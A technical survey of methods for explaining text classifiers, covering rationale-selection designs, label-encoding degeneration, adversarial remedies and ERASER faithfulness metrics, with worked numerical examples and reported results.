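Mihaila reports a 31 per cent improvement for ExpNet on CoLA, but random marking beat all 12 other methods there. ExpNet's lead over random marking is about 21 per cent, and the lower end of its confidence interval, 0.389, is barely above the random score. The other methods had to mark 15 tokens per sentence. That may have been most of a short sentence, which would explain why their scores were so similar. On a ranking measure that needs no cut-off, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

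The results on the other two datasets are good evidence that BERT's attention patterns help predict which words people will mark, even on a task that ExpNet has not trained on. They can't show that BERT relied on those words, because neither the training target nor the test measures what BERT relied on. If BERT had learned to classify reviews by their exclamation marks, ExpNet would still score best by highlighting words people mark, such as "excellent". Training only on texts that BERT classified correctly does not solve this, since BERT could have reached the correct label using features that people would not mark.

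Mihaila acknowledges that the highlights reflect "annotator reasoning patterns" rather than ground truth, but argues that agreement with people is a more principled standard for high-stakes uses. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a judge shown a plausible but unfaithful explanation suggests otherwise.

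## Selecting words first and classifying from them alone

A word with almost no attention weight can still affect the prediction, as the gender words did in the classifiers of Pruthi and colleagues. Three years earlier, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola had proposed a stricter design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. One network, the generator, reads the whole text and marks each token 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). A second network, here called the predictor, receives only the kept tokens, known as the rationale, and makes the prediction from them.

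### Rewarding short and unbroken selections

Nobody tells the generator which words to keep. The training data contain only texts and their correct ratings, and both networks learn by reducing the same cost:

cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_(t−1)|

Here z_t is the mark on token t, ŷ is the rating the predictor gives after reading the kept tokens, and y is the correct rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first penalty counts the kept tokens. The second counts the places where the marks switch between 0 and 1, which favours phrases over scattered words.

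Take the review "a superb film with a wonderful cast and a dull plot" again. In their main experiment, Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and made λ₂ twice as large. With λ₁ = 0.0003, the penalties for two possible masks are:

| Kept words | Mask | Length penalty | Switching penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a wonderful cast | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 3 × 0.0003 | 2 × 0.0006 | 0.0021 |
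| superb, wonderful, dull | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 3 × 0.0003 | 6 × 0.0006 | 0.0045 |

Suppose the correct rating is 0.6. If the predictor outputs 0.8 from "a wonderful cast", the squared error is 0.04, and the penalties of 0.0021 bring the total loss to 0.0421. If it outputs 0.65 from the three separate words, the squared error is 0.0025, and the penalties of 0.0045 bring the total loss to 0.0070. The penalties are small, so they mostly matter when selections predict about equally well.

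The generator can still drop relevant words. Dropping "wonderful" from the second mask would lower the penalty by 0.0015, so the generator should drop it unless the squared error would rise by more than that. The training objective favors selections with enough evidence for the rating, even if they leave out other words that support it.

The system makes only one prediction, from the rationale. The squared error measures how far that prediction is from the correct rating, not from the prediction of another model that read the whole text.

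### Training through a yes-or-no choice

Neural networks usually learn from gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a tiny change in each parameter. The generator gives each token a probability of being kept, then randomly draws a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop). Suppose it gives "dull" a probability of 0.70 and the draw keeps the word. A probability of 0.71 would almost certainly have led to the same draw and the same loss. The gradient through the draw is therefore zero, and the generator can't learn from it whether to raise or lower the probability.

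The average cost over all possible masks does change smoothly with the probabilities. But an 11-word review has 2,048 masks, and a review of 145 words, the average length in the experiment below, has more than 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient from a few random masks, using the identity

gradient of E[cost] = E[cost(z) × gradient of log p(z)]

where p(z) is the probability of drawing mask z. The method is known as REINFORCE.

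Suppose the generator has already selected "superb" and "wonderful" and gives "dull" a probability of 0.5, the sigmoid of a score s. The loss is 0.007 if it keeps "dull" and 0.043 if it drops it. The gradient of the log-probability of the choice with respect to s is 0.5 for keeping and −0.5 for dropping. Multiplying each gradient by the corresponding loss gives the two possible estimates, 0.0035 and −0.0215. Training moves s in the opposite direction to the estimate. The average estimate, −0.009, correctly raises s, but a draw that keeps "dull" lowers it slightly, even though keeping the word was the better choice. Training needs many draws to average out such errors, and the noise gets worse when a hundred words share one loss.

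Another approach is to replace the yes-or-no draw with a smooth function. For a single token, the Gumbel-softmax computes

z = σ((s + ln u − ln(1 − u)) / τ)

where σ is the sigmoid and u is a random number between 0 and 1. Because u does not depend on the network, one can hold it fixed and ask how a small change in s affects z, so ordinary gradients work. A low temperature τ pushes z towards 0 or 1, but z never quite reaches either. Every word would therefore still reach the predictor, if only faintly.

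Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, solve this with a distribution they call HardKuma. For each token, the generator computes two positive numbers, a and b, which control the shape of a distribution between 0 and 1. The method draws a value k from it, stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, and cuts off whatever falls outside:

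k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

z = min(1, max(0, t))

With a = b = 0.5, a random number u of 0.1 gives t = −0.057, so z is exactly 0. A u of 0.5 gives z = 0.575. A u of 0.9 gives t = 1.076, so z is exactly 1. About 16 per cent of draws are exactly 0 and 21 per cent are exactly 1. Gradients can pass through the draws in between.

The probability of an exact 0 has a simple formula, so the expected number of kept words is also a smooth function of a and b. Bastings and colleagues use this to let the developer choose how much text to keep, such as 13 per cent. Training then adjusts the penalty until the generator meets that target. With the original method, the developer has to find suitable values of λ₁ and λ₂ by trial and error.

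One drawback is that values between 0 and 1 can also occur after training. If such a value is more likely than an exact 0 or 1, the model multiplies the word's embedding by an intermediate number, so the predictor receives the word at reduced strength. A display that only marks the word as selected would not show this reduction.

### The beer-review experiment

Lei and colleagues tested their design on reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste separately. The ratings tend to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 63.5 per cent, so a model could predict the rating for smell from a sentence about taste. To discourage this, they chose reviews in which one rating was hard to predict from the others, which left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect. They excluded taste because its ratings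 were still too closely correlated with the overall score.

The test used 994 reviews in which annotators had marked the sentences about each aspect. Precision is the percentage of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. The models kept about 13 per cent of the words for appearance and 7 per cent for the other two aspects. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that selects the words and word pairs with the highest weights.

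| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Largest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues, each word chosen separately | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Lei and colleagues, choices depend on earlier ones | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

The generator learned which sentences were about which aspect without seeing the annotators' marks. But the annotators marked whole sentences, so "the" in a sentence about smell counts as much as "enticing". The measure also doesn't penalise a model for missing relevant words. A high score shows that the generator chose words from the right sentences, but provides little evidence about whether those words account for the rating. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* notes that research on models that select words first has focused on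 rationales people can interpret, while work on post hoc methods has more often focused on measures of faithfulness.

Lei and colleagues report errors close to those of a full-text model when the generator kept only a few words. In their separate test of finding similar questions on the AskUbuntu forum, using about 12 per cent of the words gave slightly better results than using the full body of each question (a mean average precision of 54.6 against 53.0), presumably because many of the other words were irrelevant. Sentiment classification needed more of the text. On film-review sentences with five grades, HardKuma kept about 40 per cent of the words and was 45.8 per cent accurate, compared with 42.2 for the sampling method and 47.4 for a full-text model.

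### Training the two parts separately

Joint training can be unreliable. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that both the sampling method and HardKuma tended to select either the whole text or nothing. On film-review sentences, the sampling method's F1 score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across five runs that differed only in their random starting point.

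Their alternative, FRESH, trains the parts one after another. The four researchers had been on opposite sides of the dispute about attention weights the year before, and FRESH makes use of those weights without relying on them to be faithful. It has three steps:

1. Train a BERT classifier on whole texts, and give each token an importance score based on attention weights or gradients.
2. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring tokens or the unbroken run of tokens with the highest total.
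3. Train a new BERT classifier on the kept text alone.

The method finishes selecting words before the last classifier starts training, so no gradient has to pass through the selection. The table compares the best version of each method by F1. The task in Evidence Inference is to identify the effect of a treatment as reported in the abstract of a medical trial, and the task in MultiRC is to decide whether a given answer to a question about a passage is correct.

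| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | Joint training by sampling | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH had four versions to choose from and the sampling method had two, which gives FRESH a small advantage. FRESH was also much more stable, with scores from 0.80 to 0.82 on the film-review sentences. HardKuma did worse than both, but this may be partly because of how Jain and colleagues set it up. They combined it with a BERT model with frozen lower layers, and they note that zeroing out embeddings may disrupt such a model. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) instead uses an LSTM for HardKuma, on the grounds that it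 does as well as BERT or better.

The result on full film reviews is weak evidence that FRESH selects the most important words. Jain and colleagues also asked people to judge the sentiment of these reviews from an unbroken run of words. People were right 92 per cent of the time with the run that FRESH selected, and 84 per cent of the time with a random run of the same length. If almost any 30 per cent of a review reveals its sentiment, a classifier can predict well even from a selection that misses the most important words.

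### Finding evidence for each class

A single selection mixes the words that support the prediction with those that count against it. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), Chang, Zhang and colleagues wanted a separate rationale for each class, like a list of pros and a list of cons.

For the positive class, their method trains three networks. One generator selects words from positive reviews, and another selects words from negative reviews. The third network, the discriminator, receives only a selection and estimates the probability that it came from a positive review. Both generators are trained to make this probability as high as possible. A second setup of the same kind selects evidence for the negative class. Each word is again either selected or left out, and Chang and colleagues compute gradients through this choice with the straight-through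 method, which uses the hard choice for the prediction but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient.

Suppose "superb" occurs in 20 per cent of positive reviews and 2 per cent of negative ones, while "film" occurs in half of both. If the first generator selects "film", the second can do so equally often, and the discriminator learns nothing. If the first selects "superb" wherever it occurs, the second can match this in only 2 per cent of its reviews. With equally many reviews of each class, the discriminator should then give "superb" a probability of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or 0.91. The first generator therefore does best by selecting words that are more common in positive reviews. The second also does best by selecting them, as often as its texts allow:

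rate of selection from negative reviews = min(rate of selection from positive reviews, frequency in negative reviews)

Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which words occur independently of one another within each class and the generators select each word independently. They also expect the game to discourage meaningless selections, such as a comma for one class and a full stop for the other.

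After training, the system doesn't need the correct label, because it runs the generator for each class on every review and produces both rationales. Chang and colleagues tested these on Amazon reviews whose writers had listed "pros" and "cons" separately, which shows where the evidence for each class should be. For the correct class, 68.7 per cent of the selected words in book reviews and 70.0 per cent in electronics reviews came from the right list, compared with 55.1 and 49.7 per cent for their version of Lei and colleagues' design. For the opposite class, which that design doesn't cover, the system's figures were 72.2 and 76.4 per cent.

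On smell in the beer reviews, the class-wise method was less precise than the earlier design, at 50.3 per cent against 70.5. Chang and colleagues suggest that the marked passages about smell often contain both praise and criticism, so a rationale for one class covers only part of them and the method has to select the remaining words from elsewhere in the review. Something similar seems to happen in one of their examples for appearance. The rationale for a positive rating, "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention", describes the beer's appearance, but the one for a negative rating, "really light body like water", comes from the reviewer's comments on how the beer feels in the mouth.

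When a classifier selects a separate rationale for each class, readers can see which class each highlight supports. Attention weights and single selections don't show this. Separate rationales still don't show how much each side's words affected the prediction, because the system can highlight words for both classes no matter how one-sided the review is.

### What an unselected word can and cannot do

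All these designs guarantee that an unselected token, whose mark is exactly 0, can't reach the predictor. If the generator keeps only "superb" and "wonderful", replacing "dull" with "brilliant" won't change the prediction unless it changes the selection. A highlight traced to one position in BERT doesn't offer this guarantee, because the vector at that position can also contain information from other tokens. These designs avoid that problem because the predictor computes its own vectors from the selected tokens alone. Reusing the generator's vectors would save time but lose the guarantee.

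The guarantee covers only the text the generator selects from. In Evidence Inference and MultiRC, the predictor also reads the whole question. The positions of the kept tokens can also carry information if the predictor can see the gaps between them.

More importantly, the guarantee holds only while the selection stays the same. The generator processes the whole text, so replacing an unselected word such as "dull" could change which words it keeps, and that could change the prediction. Jain and colleagues want faithful explanations partly so that people can detect reliance on gender, but their guarantee doesn't show whether a classifier relies on it. In the task of telling surgeons from other physicians, a generator might keep "clinic" when the text contains "she" and "operates" when it contains "he". No gender word would reach the predictor or appear in the highlight, yet the person's gender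 would have influenced the prediction. In FRESH, the selection even comes from a classifier that was trained to predict the label from the whole text.

This also limits what people can do with the highlights. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe how a developer might use them to sort errors, blaming the selection if the highlight misses the relevant passage and the predictor if the highlight contains it. Someone disputing a decision could reason the same way. But suppose a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed" that it is so short. The generator could treat "Iran" as a sign of a negative review and pass on "disappointed", which would lead the predictor to classify the review as negative too. The developer would see a sensible highlight and look for the fault in the predictor, even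 though it was in the generator.

Zheng and colleagues compare a rationale to the vector that an ordinary classifier computes just before its final layer. Both are condensed versions of the text, but nobody accepts the vector as an explanation, because the network that produced it is opaque. They argue that a rationale has the same problem, even though it consists of words. In their word-replacement experiment, HardKuma was the model whose selections changed mostly at words other than the replaced one, and many of those changes were five or more words away. With the sampling method, 78 per cent of the changes were at the replaced word itself.

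Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain why it selected a particular rationale or how the final classifier used it. The classifier's use of the rationale is easier to explain. Lei and colleagues mention that a convolutional network like Kim's could serve as the predictor. If that network had a single linear layer after max-pooling, the trace would show exactly how much each selected phrase contributed to the logit, but not why the generator selected those phrases.

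## When the selected words are meaningless

A generator can select words that have nothing to do with the class, and the predictor can still be right. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from a review of a murky, honey-coloured beer with a low head. The predictor correctly classified the review as positive about the beer's appearance, even though the generator had passed on only a full stop.

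Liu and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But the highlight does meet the usual standard for faithfulness. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) repeats the common claim that if a classifier receives only the rationale, the selected words are guaranteed to be responsible for its prediction. Here the full stop was responsible for the prediction, even though it has no bearing on how the beer looks.

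### How a full stop comes to predict the label

Suppose the training data consist of four reviews, each with one comma and one full stop:

| Review | Label | Selected token |
|---|---|---|
| Lovely colour, thick head. | Positive | . |
| Clear, bright and golden. | Positive | . |
| Murky, with no head. | Negative | , |
| Dull colour, thin head. | Negative | , |

Two of the four reviews that contain a full stop are positive, so the presence of a full stop doesn't help predict a review's label. But the generator selects the full stop only in positive reviews, so the predictor can answer "positive" whenever it receives one and always be right. The rationales are also as short as possible, so changing them would not reduce the length penalty.

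Let Y be the label, Z the selected token and g the generator. In the data,

P(Y = positive | Z = ".") = 2/4 = P(Y = positive)

while among the pairs of selections and labels that this generator produces,

P(Y = positive | Z = ".", g) = 2/2 = 1

A token can thus be independent of the label in the data but depend on it once a particular generator has selected the token. In symbols, Y ⊥ Z does not imply Y ⊥ Z | g. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work overlooked this by treating the generator's selections as ordinary samples from the data. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) uses a similar idea to define label leakage. A selector leaks if knowing that it made the selection changes the probability of the label.

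Training can strengthen a small accidental correlation. Suppose that early on the generator happens to select the full stop in 60 per cent of positive reviews and 40 per cent of negative ones. With equally many reviews of each class, the predictor learns that a review is positive with probability 0.6 when the full stop is selected. The generator can now lower the loss by selecting the full stop more often in positive reviews and less often in negative ones. Once the rates reach 90 and 10 per cent, the predictor's best estimate rises to 0.9, and training pushes the generator even harder in the same direction.

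### Fitting the labels from random fragments

Liu and colleagues tested whether a predictor could learn from selections that contained little evidence. They trained a generator on reviews of beer aroma using only the penalties for length and scattered words, so its training did not reward selecting words that express sentiment. It selected about 10 per cent of each text, more or less at random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on the full texts. On the same fragments, the full-text predictor was only about 58 per cent accurate. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned from trivial patterns.

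The 58 per cent figure may understate how much sentiment the fragments contained, because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments. The 95 per cent figure may arise because the other predictor memorised its training fragments, since it did poorly on new reviews. By contrast, a generator that always selected full stops from positive reviews would create a correlation that also held for new reviews. The experiment shows that high training accuracy is no sign of a meaningful selection. It is weaker evidence that the generator had created a code for the label, since this generator was never trained to help the predictor.

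### An attacker that looks for meaningless cues

A third network, the attacker, provides more direct evidence. It selects tokens from a review to make the predictor output the wrong class. In the toy example, it could select the full stop from "Murky, with no head." and the predictor would output "positive". If the predictor relied on "lovely" instead, the attacker could not produce this error on either negative review, because neither contains the word.

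With two classes coded as 0 and 1, the attacker learns by minimising

H(1 − Y, predictor's output for the attacker's selection)

where H is the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the target class. Liu and colleagues report that attacks on the standard design succeeded at a very high rate for all three aspects of beer they tested. The predictors had therefore learned cues that also occur in reviews of the opposite class. Not all of these need be meaningless. A review that criticises a beer's appearance may praise its taste, and the attacker can select the praise.

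The predictor then trains on the attacker's selections, with a target of 0.5 for each class. Liu and colleagues call this an instruction because it teaches the predictor to treat these tokens as noise. Training alternates between the attacker and the other two networks. The instruction also discourages the predictor from using praise for the taste when the task is to judge appearance.

An obvious worry is that the instruction will make the predictor ignore real evidence too. Liu and colleagues calculate what happens if the generator selects a token from every positive review that contains it and the attacker selects it from every negative one. If the token occurs in a share P₁ of positive reviews and P₂ of negative ones, the predictor settles on

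P(positive | token) = (P₁ + 0.5 P₂) / (P₁ + P₂)

For "superb", found in 20 per cent of positive reviews and 2 per cent of negative ones, this gives 0.95. For a full stop that occurs in every review, it gives 0.75. Under the instruction, the full stop is still of some use in this calculation, but it is a worse choice than "superb". The loss is 0.29 for a positive review represented by a full stop and 0.05 for one represented by "superb", so the generator can reduce the loss by switching. In the experiments, the attacker's success rate fell to about 50 per cent, roughly what guessing would give.

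The table gives F1 scores for how well the selected words matched those that human annotators had marked. The classifiers selected about 10 per cent of each text. FR is an earlier remedy in which the generator and predictor share the layers that process the text. Llama is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. Liu and colleagues either showed it two worked examples or fine-tuned it on the class labels, then asked it to quote the relevant words.

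| Dataset | Standard design | Standard with attacker | FR | FR with attacker | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 | 15.7 | 60.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 20.6 | 59.8 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 | 16.4 | 50.4 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 | 51.6 | 46.8 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
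| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 39.9 |

Adding the attacker helped in every row, though on hotel location it raised FR's score by only 0.2. Liu and colleagues ran each text experiment with a single random seed and argue that consistent gains across many settings make luck unlikely. That argument is reasonable for the overall direction, but not for a difference of 0.2. The comparison with Llama is mixed. Llama had no limit on how much text it could quote, and on two of the hotel datasets about half of the fine-tuned model's answers didn't include a class. The words it quoted also may not be the ones that determined its answer.

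Accuracy barely reflected the problem. On reviews of hotel service, the standard design was 97.5 per cent accurate and the version with the attacker was 97.0 per cent accurate, although the version with the attacker selected far more of the words that people had marked.

### Earlier remedies

Researchers had known about the problem since at least 2019, when Yu, Chang and colleagues named it degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. They used the term for cases where the rationale encodes the label through trivial information such as punctuation or position. For example, a generator could select the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The selection would be short and predict the label perfectly.

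To test for degeneration, Yu and colleagues trained Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's design on descriptions of how beers look and limited it to very short selections. It tended to select colour words, such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Yu and colleagues suspect that the generator used some colours as a code for "positive" and others for "negative". The evidence is not conclusive, because colour can also be a real reason to like a beer's appearance. But the classifier was right on only 76.4 per cent of held-back reviews, compared with 82.3 per cent for one given the full text. This gap is consistent with a code that did not carry over well to new reviews.

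Their remedy adds a complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words the generator left out. The generator receives an extra penalty

max(L_rationale − L_rest + h, 0)

where L_rationale is the loss when predicting from the selected words, L_rest is the loss when predicting from the remaining ones, and h is a margin. If the generator selects only a full stop, "lovely" stays among the remaining words, the complement predictor does well, and the penalty rises.

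Yu and colleagues also tried a generator that first classified the full text and then used the predicted label when selecting words, which should make a code easier to learn. The table shows the results on descriptions of appearance, with selections of about eight words. A classifier given the full text was right 87.1 per cent of the time.

| Method | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from remaining words |
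|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Standard design | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Standard with complement predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Generator that uses a predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| The same with complement predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 |

With the generator that used a predicted label, accuracy was almost as high as the full-text classifier's, yet the unselected words contained more evidence for the label than they did under random selection. This is strong evidence that the selected words were acting as a code for the label. Adding the complement predictor removed most of the problem but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

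Zheng and colleagues explain that this remedy can ensure that the highlight contains the evidence, but not that the predictor uses it. A generator could select all the relevant words and add a code, such as the first word of the review for "positive" or the first two for "negative". The complement predictor would get no useful information from the remaining words, while the main predictor could rely on the code alone. The highlight would look better than before, which would make the code harder to notice.

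*Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead required the predictor to treat rationales and full texts alike. One added loss trains the predictor's internal features for a batch of rationales to match those for the full texts in their averages and in several measures of spread and shape. Another trains the predictor to give the same probabilities for the rationale as a separate classifier gives for the full text. Adding these losses to Chang and colleagues' class-wise method raised F1 against the annotators' marks on all six beer and hotel datasets, by 0.8 to 14.2 points. In this comparison, both methods used the correct label as an input when selecting words.

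Matching the predictor's probabilities to those of the full-text classifier would not by itself rule out a code. If the full-text classifier gives a positive review a probability of 0.98, a predictor that has learned the code can also output 0.98 when the only selected text is a full stop. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) make this objection in general terms in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, noting that two predictors can produce the same outputs while interpreting their inputs differently.

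The problem also appeared when they trained the standard design on hotel reviews and then gave its predictor the full reviews instead of the rationales. On cleanliness, it labelled every full review negative, although it classified well from the generator's selections. On service, it recognised only 1 per cent of the positive reviews. A predictor that had learned to recognise praise should have found it in the full reviews too.

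Liu and colleagues' method, DAR, first trains a classifier on full texts and then freezes it. The generator must select words from which both this classifier and the ordinary predictor can recover the label. Full stops appear in reviews of both classes, and the frozen classifier can't learn a new code, so it couldn't recover the label from a full stop alone. Yu and colleagues' complement predictor, by contrast, trains alongside the generator and can learn its distortions. Liu and colleagues also tested DAR with a generator they had first trained to signal the class by selecting or skipping the first token. DAR recovered from this, but the standard design did not.

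The difference was largest with BERT. On beer appearance, the standard design with BERT was 92.1 per cent accurate, but its F1 against the annotators' marks was only 20.5. DAR was slightly less accurate, at 89.9 per cent, but its F1 was 72.8. The 2023 paper suggests that the difference may be larger with BERT because a large pre-trained model can detect very small distortions in the selected words and so learns a code more easily.

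The 2025 paper doesn't compare its method with DAR, but both papers report results on the hotel datasets with selections of about 10 per cent. DAR scored 56.0 for location, 48.4 for service and 39.5 for cleanliness. FR with the attacker scored 57.3, 47.7 and 39.4, so there is little sign that the newer method selects better words.

DAR's frozen classifier would accept a selection that combined real evidence with a code, and the ordinary predictor could still use the code. The attacker could expose this by selecting the same code from a review of the other class. Neither method would catch Zheng and colleagues' other generator, which decides the class first and then selects sentiment words to match. The predictor would have learned nothing unusual about those words, so the attacker would have no false cue to exploit.

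### Faithful highlights that still mislead

A highlighted full stop looks suspicious, but other misleading highlights may not. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* uses the term "Trojan explanation" for the more general case, in which a highlight accurately reports what the predictor received but readers misunderstand how the predictor used it. The label might depend on where the selected words are, how many capital letters they contain, or the absence of any evidence for the other classes. Readers naturally assume that the words were selected for their meaning, and the display contains no information that would correct this assumption.

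To test whether such codes were possible in existing models, Jacovi and Goldberg trained new classifiers to predict the models' decisions from the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without the words themselves. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing would be right half the time, the new classifiers correctly predicted 69.1 per cent of the decisions made by Lei and colleagues' model and 54.2 per cent of those made by FRESH. On news topics, with four classes, they correctly predicted 41.4 per cent for Lei and colleagues' model, 35.4 per cent for FRESH and 42.4 per cent for HardKuma.

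In another test, the new classifiers received only the length of the selected text and its counts of capital letters and certain punctuation marks. On IMDB, they correctly predicted 57.8 per cent of the decisions made by Lei and colleagues' model, compared with 51.2 per cent when they received the same features of the full reviews. Selecting words made these trivial features more informative about the class.

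Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove the predictors used such information. Positions could differ between classes for other reasons, for instance if positive and negative reviews tend to put their verdicts in different places. But the tests do show that the information was available and that nothing in the design kept the predictors from using it.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that a highlight must not only reflect the computation faithfully but also serve the purpose readers attribute to it. Readers may take the highlight as a summary, made before any decision and containing everything that mattered, or as evidence chosen to support a decision already made. A design that selects words first and then predicts can guarantee neither, because the generator may already have decided the class when it selects the words. In one invented example, a long review weighs a book holder's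 strength and size against its price and loose clamps, but the highlight is the single word "nice". A customer who thinks sturdiness should have mattered cannot tell from that word whether it did.

They propose reversing the order, so that a classifier first predicts from the full text and a selector then chooses some words. A final check confirms that the same classifier reaches the same class from those words alone. The choice of words can't transmit a hidden decision, because the classifier has already made its prediction, and the classifier loses no accuracy. However, the highlighted words now serve only as supporting evidence, and the design no longer guarantees that unselected words had no direct influence on the prediction.

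The check is also easy to pass when there are only two classes. If the classifier labels a lone full stop positive, a full stop will pass as evidence for every positive prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg recognise that many selections can pass, and look for words that explain why the classifier chose one class over a particular alternative. Zheng and colleagues object that classifiers can behave arbitrarily on text with words masked out, which Jacovi and Goldberg try to limit by including randomly masked texts in the classifier's training. Zheng and colleagues still prefer the rationale to come before the prediction, provided that people can understand how the generator selects it.

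## Deleting the highlighted words and keeping only them

Jacovi and Goldberg propose running the classifier again on the highlighted words alone. Another test runs it on everything except those words. Neither test requires access to the classifier's internals, so both work on all the designs described so far and on post hoc methods. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) made these tests the standard way to compare highlights by defining sufficiency and comprehensiveness as scores and releasing a set of tasks to compute them on.

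### The ERASER benchmark

The benchmark has seven datasets. The shortest texts are in e-SNLI (16 tokens on average), where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and CoS-E (28 tokens), which has multiple-choice common-sense questions. The film reviews, MultiRC and FEVER, where the classifier checks claims against a source, have texts of a few hundred tokens. The longest texts are the Wikipedia pages in BoolQ (about 3,600 tokens), which answer yes-or-no questions, and the full trial reports in Evidence Inference (about 4,800). People marked the supporting words or sentences in all seven datasets, but the two deletion scores don't depend on those marks.

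Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class for the full text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Both scores use the probability of the class predicted for the full text, even if the shortened text would get a different label. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive. This falls to 0.60 without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.35, and to 0.90 with only those words, so sufficiency is 0.05. A good highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

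With an attribution, someone has to decide how many tokens to delete. DeYoung and colleagues average over several answers. They delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens in turn and average the falls in probability:

average comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σ_k [m(x) − m(x without r_k)]

Here B is the set of cut-offs, and r_k contains the tokens up to the k-th one. They average sufficiency in the same way.

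To provide baseline scores, they trained for each dataset a classifier that passed BERT's vectors through an LSTM and then an attention layer. For the two datasets with the longest texts, they replaced BERT with ordinary word embeddings. They ranked the tokens by attention weight, by gradient, by LIME and at random. In the table, the first number in each cell is comprehensiveness and the second is sufficiency.

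| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Film reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
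| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME scores best on both measures in six of the seven datasets. Attention weights often do little better than a random order, and on e-SNLI their sufficiency is worse than random. This fits what Serrano and Smith found when they removed attention weights one at a time.

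However, LIME has an advantage in this comparison because its random deletions estimate something very close to what the test measures. The table's random column gives a baseline for the other scores. On film reviews, a sufficiency of 0.097 looks good because random highlights of the same lengths score 0.330, but on FEVER a score of 0.122 is no better than random. On Evidence Inference and BoolQ, the classifiers were poor (F1 scores of 0.429 and 0.471), and most comprehensiveness scores are close to zero.

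DeYoung and colleagues didn't compute these scores for models that select words before classifying, because they regard those models as faithful by construction. They present their measures as a starting point and call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

### An exact trace with a bad score

The measures can be tried on the small max-pooled network from earlier, where the explanation is known to be exact. In the trace for "a superb film with a wonderful cast and a dull plot", "superb" adds 3.0 to the score for a positive label, "dull" subtracts 2.0, and "wonderful" adds nothing, so the probability of a positive label is 0.731.

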